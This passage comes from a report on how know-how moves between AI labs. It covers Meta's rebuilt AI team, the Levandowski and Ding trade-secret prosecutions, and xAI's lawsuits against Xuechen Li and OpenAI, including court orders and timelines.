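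*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports the view that computing mattered most. It attributes 80–90 per cent of the performance differences among frontier models to the amount of computing used to train them. But that amount grew about 5,000-fold at the frontier over the period the paper covers, so the figure mainly explains why later models beat earlier ones. It is much less useful for explaining why one rich lab is ahead of another at a given time. Across all the models, effects specific to each company explained 14–18 per cent of the differences. Among smaller models, some developers needed up to 61 times less computing than others for the same performance.

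Llama 4 shows that computing power alone was not enough, since Meta already owned one of the world's largest collections of AI chips when it trained that model. According to The Next Web, Meta says Muse Spark achieved its reasoning ability with less than a tenth of the computing used for the larger Llama 4 model. If that is right, better methods must account for much of the improvement. Outsiders cannot easily check the figure, since Meta did not release Muse Spark's weights. A year of published research by other labs would also have made Meta more efficient, whoever it employed.

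Zuckerberg has given a different explanation for Llama 4's failure. In an interview that Long reports in *扎克伯格谈Muse*, he blamed the way he had organised the team. He had organised it like the team behind Instagram's recommendation system, with hundreds or even a thousand people working in parallel, whereas training a language model needs a small group working closely together. The new lab had roughly 200 researchers, who reported directly to Wang. Liu quotes a podcast in which Zuckerberg also said that Meta had picked the best of its existing staff and given each researcher a large share of computing power. Some of these changes would have helped even if Meta had hired nobody. But knowing how to organise such a team is also know-how, and people from OpenAI or DeepMind would have seen it done.

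The hiring also influenced the spending. In *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Zuckerberg recalls discussing a commitment of $100 billion or $200 billion at the end of 2025, before he had seen the new models. He asked Wang whether he was sure it would work. A company is more likely to take that risk if it trusts its researchers, so part of the computing budget's effect may be indirectly due to the people Meta hired.

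Even the recruits' contribution was not all know-how from their old labs. An exceptionally able researcher helps any employer, with or without a rival's secrets. To separate ability from inside knowledge, Meta would have had to hire fifty equally able people who had never worked at a frontier lab and compare the results. The dates suggest that specific secrets played a limited role. Most of the recruits left their old employers in mid-2025, so any training recipe they remembered was more than a year old by the time Muse Wonder appeared. Such recipes may have helped Meta build its first model, but they cannot explain how it kept up with rivals' methods from 2026. For that, it needed the recruits' skill, new research or information from elsewhere.

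Other companies got about as far without a similar round of hiring from American labs. In August 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 had 57 points on the index, three more than Meta's latest model, and another Chinese model had tied with Meta in July, so a lab can get within a few months of the frontier by other routes. The recruits were probably necessary for Meta to recover as quickly as it did, since its previous team had fallen behind despite having plenty of chips. But it would be a mistake to credit them with all of the five or six months by which Meta narrowed the gap, and this case offers no good way to tell whether their old labs' know-how was worth one of those months or four.

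### Three researchers return to OpenAI

In January 2026 know-how moved in the opposite direction, from a start-up back to the lab its founders had left, when Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines Lab. The three had been on the founding team of the start-up, which was started by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. They left during what Fortune (2026) calls a wave of defections from the company, then valued at $12 billion. Thinking Machines was still releasing models in November 2026.

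Unlike the moves to Anthropic and Meta, Zoph's return to OpenAI came with an allegation about confidential information. The Decoder reports that a journalist, citing two sources, said Thinking Machines had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct", and that another source told Wired he had passed confidential company information to competitors. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns and that Zoph's return had been in preparation for several weeks.

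The allegation is anonymous and unproven, and it does not identify the information or the competitors. Confidential information could mean a training method, or equally product plans or the names of colleagues who were thinking of leaving. The case is therefore poor evidence that technical secrets moved to OpenAI. The three researchers had learned much of what they knew about training models while working at OpenAI, and they could use it there again without disclosing anything that belonged to Thinking Machines.

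## Two Google engineers prosecuted for copying files: Levandowski and Ding

Copying files leaves records that can support a criminal charge as well as a lawsuit. American prosecutors have charged two engineers who copied thousands of files from Google while preparing to work elsewhere. Anthony Levandowski took designs for self-driving cars in 2015 and within a year was running Uber's competing programme. Linwei Ding began taking documents about AI chips and supercomputers in 2022 and founded a start-up in China. Courts convicted both men, but in each case more than four years passed between the first copying and the sentence. Prosecutors did not show in either case that the files had helped anyone build a competing product.

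### Levandowski's move to Uber

Levandowski helped found Google's self-driving car project, which became a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016. He specialised in lidar, a sensor that measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses. According to Waymo, he downloaded about 14,000 files from the project's design server on 11 December 2015, including layouts of its lidar circuit boards, copied them to an external drive and then wiped his work laptop. He resigned about six weeks later and founded Otto, a start-up developing self-driving trucks. In August 2016 Uber announced that it was buying Otto, for shares that press reports valued at about $680 million, and put Levandowski in charge of all its self-driving work.

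Google had logs of the downloads, but Waymo says that an email from a supplier led it to sue. In December 2016 a maker of lidar components copied a Waymo employee, apparently by accident, on an email about Uber's circuit board. The attached drawing closely resembled Waymo's design. Waymo sued Uber in February 2017, 14 months after the downloads.

In May 2017 Judge William Alsup ordered Uber to take Levandowski off all work on lidar, to do what it could to get the files returned, and to identify everyone who had learned anything from them. The DTSA allows such conditions because they rested on evidence of copying and did not stop Levandowski from working for Uber. Alsup let Uber keep developing its cars, including their lidar. He also referred the matter to federal prosecutors, which judges rarely do in a civil suit. Levandowski refused to testify, citing his right not to incriminate himself,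 and Uber fired him at the end of the month for failing to cooperate.

### What reached Uber

Uber had good reason to suspect that Levandowski had Google's files. Before completing the purchase, it had a forensic firm examine devices belonging to him and several colleagues. He told the investigators that he had found five disks of Google material at home and destroyed them, but they found he still had other Google material. Uber completed the purchase anyway, having promised to protect him against many of the claims Google might bring.

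The evidence that Uber used the files was much weaker. Waymo's lawyers and experts inspected Uber's offices and computers for months without publicly identifying the 14,000 files there. Alsup still concluded in May 2017 that some information from the files had probably ended up in Uber's lidar. But he also thought Waymo was claiming too much, since some of its supposed secrets were general approaches that followed from well-known physics. Waymo originally listed more than a hundred secrets and took eight to trial.

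The jury never ruled on those eight, because the companies settled on the fifth day of the trial, in February 2018. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and promised to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its hardware and software. Dara Khosrowshahi, who had become Uber's chief executive after the purchase, said he did not believe any trade secrets had reached Uber. The settlement's size does not prove him wrong, since Uber was preparing to go public and wanted to end an embarrassing trial. However, an independent expert later reviewed Uber's software under the settlement. Uber told investors in 2019 that the expert had made adverse findings about some functions, which it might have to redesign or license.

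Some of Waymo's know-how therefore probably did reach Uber, but nobody has shown how much time it saved. Uber still sold its self-driving unit in December 2020 without having launched a driverless service. It is also hard to tell what came from the files and what came from people. Levandowski had worked on lidar for years and several Google colleagues had joined him at Otto, so they might have designed a similar board without opening the files.

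### One count and a pardon

In August 2019 a grand jury charged Levandowski with 33 counts of stealing or trying to steal trade secrets. He pleaded guilty to one in March 2020. That count concerned a weekly status report that listed the project's goals, progress and technical problems, including some the team had already overcome. His plea agreement put the loss from this theft at up to $1.5 million, a tiny fraction of what Uber had paid to settle.

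Judge Alsup called Levandowski's offense the biggest trade-secret crime he had ever seen and sentenced him to 18 months in prison, to begin once the pandemic had eased. He also ordered him to pay a $95,000 fine and about $757,000 in restitution. Levandowski never went to prison, because President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. Google also won about $179 million from him in a private arbitration over his employment contract, partly because he had recruited colleagues for a competing business. He filed for bankruptcy after the award.

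### Ding's documents

Ding joined Google in 2019 to write software that helps graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI companies train their models, run efficiently in its data centres. From May 2022 until the spring of 2023, he uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to a personal cloud account, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). Prosecutors later put the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, Courthouse News reported in *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*.

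The charges concerned the machines on which Google trains models rather than the models themselves. The documents covered the internal specifications of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips it designs for itself, as well as its GPU systems and a custom network card. They also covered the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) adds that some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing and to make it less dependent on Nvidia.

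Google restricted these documents to staff whose work required them and logged transfers out of its network. Ding's job gave him legitimate access, and he changed the form of the material before uploading it, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

In June 2022, less than a month after Ding's first upload, the head of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu emailed him about becoming its chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about Rongshu or Zhisuan. MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator, agreed to invest in Zhisuan for a 7 per cent stake. In November 2023 Ding circulated a company document that mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and continued, "we just need to replicate and upgrade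 it". He told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*.

Google first noticed a problem in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but did not mention the thousand files he had uploaded earlier. At the end of the month, Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing. It only then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was 19 months old. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building on days when he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he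 was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

As in Levandowski's case, Google could reconstruct the copying from its logs but did not check them until something else made it suspicious. A lab that relies on its logs to protect its secrets may therefore learn of a theft only after the files have left the country.

### Why the files did little for Zhisuan

Judge Vince Chhabria, who presided over the case in San Francisco, found that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and appeared incapable of getting his start-up off the ground. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers relied on these findings in asking for a light sentence. The judge also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

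Zhisuan had little time, and the FBI's search probably ended any chance it had. But its failure also fits the history of weapons programmes, in which documents did not make up for missing people and equipment. Ding had worked on software for GPUs, while many of the documents described TPUs, which other teams had designed. To build Google's supercomputer from them, Zhisuan would have needed chip designers, a manufacturer and a lot of money.

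Uber was much better placed to use what Levandowski took, because it had money, a self-driving programme and engineers who had worked on the same designs. A rival AI lab would be in a similar position, so Ding's case is weak evidence that stolen files are harmless. A company with its own chip team might have learned a good deal from the files he took.

### When copying becomes a crime

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made the theft of trade secrets a federal crime. It uses the same definition of a trade secret as the civil law. The government has to prove that the defendant knowingly took, copied or passed on a secret without authorisation. It must also prove that the defendant meant the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would harm the owner. An engineer who carelessly keeps old work files may break a contract but does not commit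 this crime. Copying files with the required intent is enough for a conviction, even if they never reach a competitor. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison for each count.

Economic espionage is a separate offence with a maximum sentence of 15 years. The defendant must intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Ding argued before his trial that the offence covers only thefts sponsored by a foreign government. Chhabria rejected the argument because the statute contains no such requirement, Courthouse News reports. At a hearing in April 2025, he nevertheless said that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

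The jury heard the case in January 2026. Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets. After three hours of deliberation, the jurors convicted him on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of material (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* quotes an FBI official who called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

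On 20 August 2026, less than seven months after that conviction, Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and upheld the seven for theft. The prosecution had tied the theft to the uploads that ended in April 2023, but the evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards. This evidence included his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai and his company's plans to sell to government agencies and universities. Prosecutors argued that his download of the same files to a personal laptop in December 2023 was part of one continuing crime, but Chhabria replied that they had never put this to the jury. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as writing that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

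On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison and two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Miller reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss.

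MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in late 2026 that Ding was appealing. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four Chinese investment entities (IANS, *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft*, 2026). It used a law that targets foreign organisations involved in significant thefts of American trade secrets. Such sanctions do not depend on the espionage charges that had failed in court.

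### Why prosecutors rarely pursue remembered knowledge

The criminal statute also covers anyone who "communicates, or conveys" a secret without authorisation, so a researcher who tells a new team an old employer's training recipe from memory could in principle commit a crime. In practice, prosecutors choose cases that involve copying. The criminal investigation of Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer, also followed allegations of copied files.

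One reason is that copying files creates most of the proof. Logs recorded what Levandowski and Ding took and when. Their attempts to hide it, such as wiping a laptop or signing a false statement, helped show intent. A researcher who answers a colleague's question in a meeting leaves no such evidence. The only witnesses would be people at the new lab, who would be reluctant to admit hearing a competitor's secret.

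Prosecutors would also have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the researcher knew the information was a secret. Civil courts already struggle to separate secrets from an employee's general skill, even though they apply a lower standard of proof. A defendant who sincerely believed a method was common knowledge in the field would have a strong defence, even if a court later decided the method belonged to the old employer. The 1996 Act's supporters in Congress also said they did not intend it to apply to employees who change jobs and use the general knowledge and skills they have acquired.

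Levandowski's guilty plea shows how much a criminal case can depend on copying files. As a senior engineer on the project, he would have known much of what was in the weekly status report, including which problems the team had already solved. If he had told Uber about these from memory, prosecutors would probably never have charged him.

### Years from copying to judgment

The table counts the months from each man's first known copying, in December 2015 for Levandowski and May 2022 for Ding.

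| Stage | Levandowski | Ding |
|---|---|---|
| First lawsuit or FBI search | 14 months | 20 months |
| Court order limiting his work or the use of the files | 17 months | none before the criminal case |
| Indictment | 44 months | 22 months |
| Guilty plea or verdict | 51 months | 44 months |
| Sentence | 56 months | 52 months |

AI changed a great deal in the four years between Ding's first upload and his sentence. OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT when he made that upload, and by the time he was sentenced, Meta had rebuilt its AI team and brought its models to within a few months of the frontier. Training recipes can become outdated much faster, as OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws did when DeepMind corrected them two years later.

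Chip designs probably stay useful somewhat longer, but they also lose value over time. The first indictment against Ding, in March 2024, mentioned software designs for the fourth and sixth versions of the TPU. Google announced the sixth version that May and the seventh in April 2025, nine months before the verdict. A competitor would have gained most from the sixth design while it was secret, although a company several generations behind could still learn from it.

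A conviction therefore comes too late to protect a lead of a few months. The order against Uber came less than three months after Waymo sued, which is fast enough to matter. But by then Levandowski had been free to use the files for well over a year, so most of the delay that harmed Waymo came before the lawsuit.

Criminal law can still protect know-how by deterring people from copying it. Both men spent years under investigation and lost their careers at leading companies, which is a serious penalty even if the prison term is less than a year or, as in Levandowski's case, never served. That would probably deter most researchers with a well-paid future in California, especially since a competing lab would hire them without the files. The threat is weaker for someone who plans to leave the country. If Ding's flight had been two days earlier, American prosecutors might never have been able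 to try him.

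## xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took 17 days to discover that an engineer, Xuechen Li, had apparently copied its files, whereas Google took 19 months to find Ding's first uploads. Three weeks later, in September 2025, a federal judge barred Li from working on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) at any competitor. OpenAI, which had offered him a job, withdrew the offer. No trial has tested xAI's account of what he did, and the judge made only preliminary findings about it.

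### From the share sales to the lawsuit

Li joined xAI in February 2024, the year he received a doctorate in computer science from Stanford. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he was one of the company's first 20 or so engineers. He helped develop and train its main model, Grok, and had access to components across all of its technology. xAI paid him partly in shares and, in the summer of 2025, helped him sell about $7 million of them. It says it arranged the second of two sales because it wanted to keep him.

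The table lists the dates xAI alleges. OpenAI (2025) confirmed the dates of its job offer in its formal answer to a later suit.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Li receives $4.7 million from the first share sale | xAI |
| 25 July | Li receives $2.2 million from the second sale and copies files from his work laptop to personal storage | xAI |
| 28 July | Li resigns | xAI |
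| 28 July | OpenAI sends Li a job offer, which he accepts by 1 August | OpenAI |
| 1 August | On his last day, Li signs a certificate that he has returned all of xAI's documents | xAI |
| 11 August | xAI finds the copying in its security logs and demands the files back | xAI |
| 14–15 August | Li admits taking the files | xAI |
| 18 August | Li agrees to let investigators search his accounts and devices | xAI |

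The two companies disagree slightly about the job offer. xAI says Li accepted it before he resigned, which is possible only if he received it, accepted it and resigned on the same day. If OpenAI's dates are right, he copied the files three days before he had an offer, although he was already talking to an OpenAI recruiter.

xAI says that Li deleted his browser history and system logs, and renamed and compressed the files before uploading them. Its security software recorded the transfer anyway, but nobody looked at the record until a routine review ten days after he had left. xAI says it had let him go without investigating because he signed the certificate. If it had checked the logs when he resigned, it would probably have found the upload while he was still an employee. Any lab could make that check for every leaver at little cost.

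Li met xAI's lawyers twice in mid-August, accompanied by a criminal defence lawyer. According to the complaint, he admitted, aloud and in a handwritten statement, that he had intentionally taken files and covered his tracks. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) summarised this as an admission that he stole the secrets to bring them to OpenAI, but the complaint's account of the admission does not mention that purpose or quote the statement. Li did not immediately reply to Bloomberg Law's request for comment, and in court his lawyers relied on his right to silence.

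The agreement of 18 August soon broke down. Li handed over passwords, but not the one for the account that held the uploaded files. xAI says he had changed that password on the day he received its letter. His lawyer replied that Li did not remember it. xAI says it also found accounts he had not disclosed, some of which contained its material. It sued on 28 August, 34 days after the alleged copying.

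### What xAI says he took

The complaint is vague about the files, describing them as "cutting-edge AI technologies" with better features than OpenAI's ChatGPT. It lists model weights, training data and tuning methods among the things xAI keeps secret, but does not say Li took any of them. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), which covered the first hearing, reported an accusation that he had stolen the "entire code base".

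xAI's later suit against OpenAI was more specific. As OpenAI's *Notice of Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) summarises it, xAI alleged that Li uploaded its source code to a personal cloud account and then downloaded it to his own laptop. According to Sarah Tishler, in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an amended version of that suit says that he took all of Grok's source code, and counts xAI's training and fine-tuning processes as part of it. If so, Li had much of the training recipe as well as the software. But without the weights, a competitor would still have to train its own model.

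xAI may not need to prove that any of this was a trade secret. It also sued Li for breach of contract, fraud and taking computer data without permission. His employment agreement defines confidential information to include anything non-public that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage, which is much broader than the definition in the DTSA. To win on the contract, xAI would mainly have to show that he kept such information after he left.

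### Could the files have saved a rival billions?

In its complaint, xAI says the material would be worth "billions in R&D dollars" and years of engineers' time to a rival such as OpenAI. It gives no calculation, but says it invested billions in developing its technology and seems to treat that cost as the amount a rival would save. The two amounts would be equal only if the rival had none of the technology, needed all of it, and could get from the code everything xAI had paid for.

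Code cannot replace most of what a lab pays for. The complaint says that a leading model requires data, expert staff and computing infrastructure, including thousands of GPUs. OpenAI agreed with this, although it denied almost everything else. A competitor with a complete copy of xAI's code would still have to buy or rent the chips, collect the data and pay for its own training run.

The code could spare a rival some of the trial and error. By rough estimates, experiments and failed attempts accounted for about three-quarters of GPT-3's computing cost. If the same were true of a lab that had spent $4 billion on computing, its finished code would reflect $3 billion worth of experiments. A company with plenty of chips and data but no good training system might then save a very large sum by using that code. Meta was close to that position in the summer of 2025.

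Even Meta would have saved only part of it. Code contains the choices that worked, but often not the reasons for them, and it omits most of the failures. Meta would also have had to adapt the code to its own cluster. Some of the same lessons are available free in published papers, as Meta had found with GPT-3.

OpenAI had much less to gain, because it already had code that worked. xAI's code would have helped only where it contained a better method that OpenAI did not know and could fit into its own systems. One such method could still be valuable. For example, a method that cut training costs by 5 per cent would save $500 million a year for a company that spends $10 billion a year on training. To save billions, OpenAI would have needed several improvements of that size, or one that no other lab discovered for years.

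The claim about saving years of engineering is even weaker. xAI says it entered the market in November 2023 and built perhaps the world's most advanced model within two years, so a competitor could save years of work only if it was starting from almost nothing.

A rival would also need people who understood the code. Ding had not designed the chips described in his documents, but Li had worked on much of xAI's system and could have explained how it fitted together, so the files would have been worth far more to OpenAI if it also had him. He could have supplied a good part of that value from memory, but the files would have added exact settings and many small details that people rarely remember.

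### An order that kept Li out of his field

Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary restraining order on 2 September, five days after xAI sued. Such an order is meant to prevent harm until the court can hold a fuller hearing. Bloomberg Law reported that Li's lawyer had conceded early in that day's hearing that Lin would issue one. Lin found that xAI's evidence met the requirements for the order, which are much easier to meet than the burden of proof at trial.

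*Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) gave Li three business days to surrender his devices and online accounts for up to 14 days, so that experts could find and delete xAI's information. He also had to provide his passwords and list every place where he had stored that information, and he could not use, disclose or destroy it. xAI had drafted the order, and Lin softened some of it. She let him buy new devices and open new accounts, as long as he moved nothing to them from the old ones, and she exempted devices and accounts he had not used since joining xAI.

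Two other terms match xAI's request almost word for word. Li could not hold any role "pertaining to generative AI" at OpenAI or any other competitor, or communicate about generative AI with any competitor's directors, staff, agents, suppliers, consultants or customers. Both bans applied until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of its confidential information.

These terms went much further than an ordinary bar on using files, under which an engineer returns the files, promises not to use them and can start the new job the next day. Li could not do the job at all, whether or not he would have used anything he had copied. The ban on communication covered public knowledge as well as xAI's secrets, so he could not discuss a published paper with a researcher at Google. It also included customers, so it might have covered anyone who paid for ChatGPT.

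While the bans applied, they therefore protected what Li remembered as well as what he had copied. California law normally denies employers protection for what former employees remember, and the DTSA limits it too. Lin gave her reasons aloud at the hearing, and the written order does not explain how the bans fit these rules. Most likely, they rested on evidence of copying and would end once the files were gone. They also left Li free to work for OpenAI on something other than generative AI, though such work is hard to imagine. Judge Alsup's order against Uber had been narrower, keeping Levandowski only from work on lidar.

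The whole order was to expire on 7 October, after five weeks, unless Lin extended it. The two sides could agree on a later hearing only if they also agreed that there was good cause to extend the order until then. Beck Reed Riden reports that the next hearing was later set for 2 December, so the restrictions probably lasted about three months. The bans on work and communication could have ended sooner only if xAI confirmed the deletion. xAI had no deadline for doing so, and it could hardly confirm that an account was empty without the password.

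Three months is a long time to keep a researcher away from a rival when a lab's lead may be only a few months. But xAI could obtain the order only because it had evidence that Li had copied files. An engineer with the same knowledge who had not copied any files could have started at OpenAI on 19 August, as Li had planned. Once xAI had its files back, Li too could have used whatever general skill he had gained at xAI.

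### The FBI and the right to silence

The day before xAI sued, FBI agents searched Li and his home, car and hotel room. According to his court filings, as summarised by Beck Reed Riden, they took three phones, several computers, notebooks and a flash drive, and the authorities told him he was the subject of a criminal investigation. He could not hand some of his devices to xAI because the FBI already had them.

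The investigation also gave Li a reason not to cooperate. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to give evidence against themselves. If Li listed the accounts that held xAI's files, or supplied the password to one, he would in effect admit that he had the files and controlled the account, which is much the same thing prosecutors would have to prove. His lawyers argued that xAI's questions were designed to help the police fill gaps in their case.

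Lin had expected this problem. In the restraining order she wrote that the bans on using the files and on working for or talking to competitors did not appear to raise it, so those bans applied immediately. Li could object to the parts that required him to hand things over or answer questions. On 9 September she ruled that he had to appear for questioning under oath but could refuse individual questions. She also allowed xAI to start seeking evidence from other people and companies.

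If a defendant in a civil case stays silent, the court may infer that the answers would have been damaging. That inference could help xAI win against Li, but xAI still would not know where its files were or who had seen them. A criminal investigation may therefore hinder a company that wants its secrets back quickly, even though the threat of prosecution deters other employees from copying files.

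### The withdrawn offer and the position in late 2026

OpenAI had revoked Li's offer by early October 2025, and he never worked there. OpenAI says it did not ask him to take any code, and that he neither transferred any to it nor told it he had any. xAI's complaint against Li does not allege that he gave the files to anyone. So there is no public evidence that OpenAI gained anything from the files, and it lost an engineer it could lawfully have hired for his skill and memory.

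Lin permanently dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI in June 2026, the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. That decision did not clear Li. When Lin dismissed an earlier version of the suit in February, she wrote that xAI "may state misappropriation claims against a couple of its former employees", according to the Daily Journal's *xAI’s lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*. She presumably had Li in mind, but she was saying only that xAI might have a case against those employees.

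Press and legal reports through late 2026 show no criminal charges against Li and no judgment or settlement in xAI's suit against him. Prosecutors may still charge him. About 15 months had passed since the FBI's searches, and prosecutors charged Levandowski 30 months after Waymo sued Uber.

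## xAI's suit against OpenAI

On 24 September 2025, four weeks after it sued Li, xAI sued OpenAI in the same federal court in San Francisco. A win could have stopped a competitor from using xAI's know-how, if OpenAI had any of it, whereas the case against Li could recover files and money from one engineer. Judge Rita Lin, who was already hearing the case against Li, dismissed the new suit in February 2026 and again in June. It never reached discovery, the stage when each side must hand over relevant documents.

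### Eight departures and one recruiter

xAI named or described eight employees who it said had left for OpenAI at around the same time. It accused OpenAI of recruiting them for their access to its secrets, chiefly its source code and its knowledge of how to build and run data centres. The table sets xAI's original allegations beside the answers that OpenAI filed in October 2025.

| Subject | xAI's allegation | OpenAI's answer |
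|---|---|---|
| Xuechen Li | Copied source code while OpenAI was recruiting him, and disclosed secrets in an interview presentation on 13 July | It neither asked for the code nor received it, Li never worked there, and he gave no presentation on that date |
| An OpenAI recruiter | Sent Li a link to a cloud folder on 24 July, the day before he copied the code | The folder held documents about pay and benefits, and Li could not upload anything to it |
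| Jimmy Fraiture, an engineer | Copied source code to his own device on 31 July, the day after he accepted OpenAI's offer | By xAI's own account, he deleted it before he started at OpenAI on 2 September |
| A senior finance executive | Took knowledge of xAI's data centres to a similar job at OpenAI | He had access to the information because of his job, and first spoke to OpenAI several weeks after leaving xAI |
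| Five other employees | Joined OpenAI after having access to xAI's secrets | xAI accused them of nothing except changing jobs |

The recruiter's messages were the only direct link between OpenAI and the copying. The recruiter had contacted both Li and Fraiture on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Around the time of one of Li's downloads, the recruiter answered Li with "nw!", presumably short for "no worries", but xAI did not know what Li had written. OpenAI said the recruiter had known nothing about any download, and it published the emails about the cloud folder. xAI wrote in its own complaint that Li sent the code to his personal account, which fits OpenAI's explanation better than a plan to deliver it through the folder.

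xAI's complaint also supplied the best defence on Fraiture. OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) points out that, according to xAI, he kept the code for "at least a few weeks" and deleted it while on garden leave, a period in which a leaver is still paid but may not work. Someone who no longer has a file cannot copy from it at a new job. Fraiture could still remember what he had worked on at xAI, but that would be equally true if he had never copied anything.

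The claim about the finance executive, who had worked at xAI for only three months, came closest to a complaint about know-how alone, since xAI did not say he had taken any files. xAI said he had called its data-centre operations its "secret sauce" and had refused, with profanity, to sign a certificate when he left. OpenAI replied that he had used the phrase for the data-centre team. If so, he was describing people's skill rather than a trade secret. OpenAI also said he had left because he would not tolerate unlawful activity he had seen at xAI, which he had alleged in a separate arbitration claim.

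### February 2026: nothing about OpenAI's own conduct

OpenAI asked Lin to dismiss the suit without a trial. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they make the alleged wrongdoing plausible rather than just possible. Lin therefore had to decide whether xAI's account, if true, would make OpenAI liable, and she never decided whether Li or Fraiture had taken anything.

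She ruled on 24 February that it would not. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, according to the Daily Journal. *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a tentative ruling from late January, gives her reasoning in more detail. The final decision reached the same result.

On direct misappropriation, Lin saw no facts suggesting that OpenAI itself had acquired, disclosed or used xAI's secrets. xAI had already claimed that Li disclosed secrets in an interview, but it gave no reason to think OpenAI knew that the secrets were xAI's or that he had obtained them improperly.

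xAI's second theory was inducement, meaning that OpenAI had encouraged the employees to take the files. It relied mainly on timing. Two employees had been exchanging encrypted messages with the same recruiter at around the time they copied source code. Lin accepted these facts but did not think they made encouragement plausible. A recruiter has to talk to candidates shortly before they change jobs, which is also when a dishonest employee is most likely to copy files, so the two events would often coincide even if the recruiter knew nothing.

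Employers can also be liable for wrongs that their staff commit in the course of their work, even when the employer has forbidden them. OpenAI's rule that new staff must not bring in other companies' secrets would therefore not have protected it. But an employer is not liable on this basis for copying that takes place before someone starts the job. xAI needed facts suggesting that an employee had used its secrets while working for OpenAI, at least partly for OpenAI's benefit.

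None of the eight met this test. Li had never worked at OpenAI, partly because xAI had obtained a court order that kept him out. As Beck Reed Riden point out, the order protected xAI in the short term but removed any basis for arguing that OpenAI had used Li's files. The finance executive's rudeness did not suggest that he had used any secrets, since people have many reasons to be angry with an employer they are leaving. xAI had accused two others of sharing information with an unnamed third party, but had not shown that the information included trade secrets or that they had shared it for OpenAI. Another had tried to get into xAI's information and failed. xAI described no specific act by the remaining two.

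That left Fraiture, who had started a similar job at OpenAI about a month after allegedly copying the code. Lin thought that holding OpenAI responsible without evidence of use would be "a hair's breadth away from imposing liability based on mere possession". Any company could then be sued for hiring someone who, without its knowledge, had taken files when leaving their last job.

A plaintiff can meet this standard without a confession. In July 2025 Lin had allowed the freight company Flexport to continue a similar claim against a start-up, Freightmate AI. Flexport said a former employee had kept its files after joining Freightmate, which then launched a product with functions similar to the stolen code's. xAI, by contrast, had not alleged that Fraiture still had its code, and had not identified anything in an OpenAI product that resembled it.

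Lin also dismissed a claim under California's unfair-competition law because the state's trade-secret statute replaces other civil claims based on the same conduct. She gave xAI until 17 March to revise its other claims.

### June 2026: what Li may have said in an interview

xAI first asked for six more months, so that it could look for evidence through other litigation. Lin refused on 9 March. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026), she held that xAI should have investigated properly before it sued. xAI then filed a new complaint that relied on Li and, above all, on the presentation he had supposedly given while OpenAI was recruiting him.

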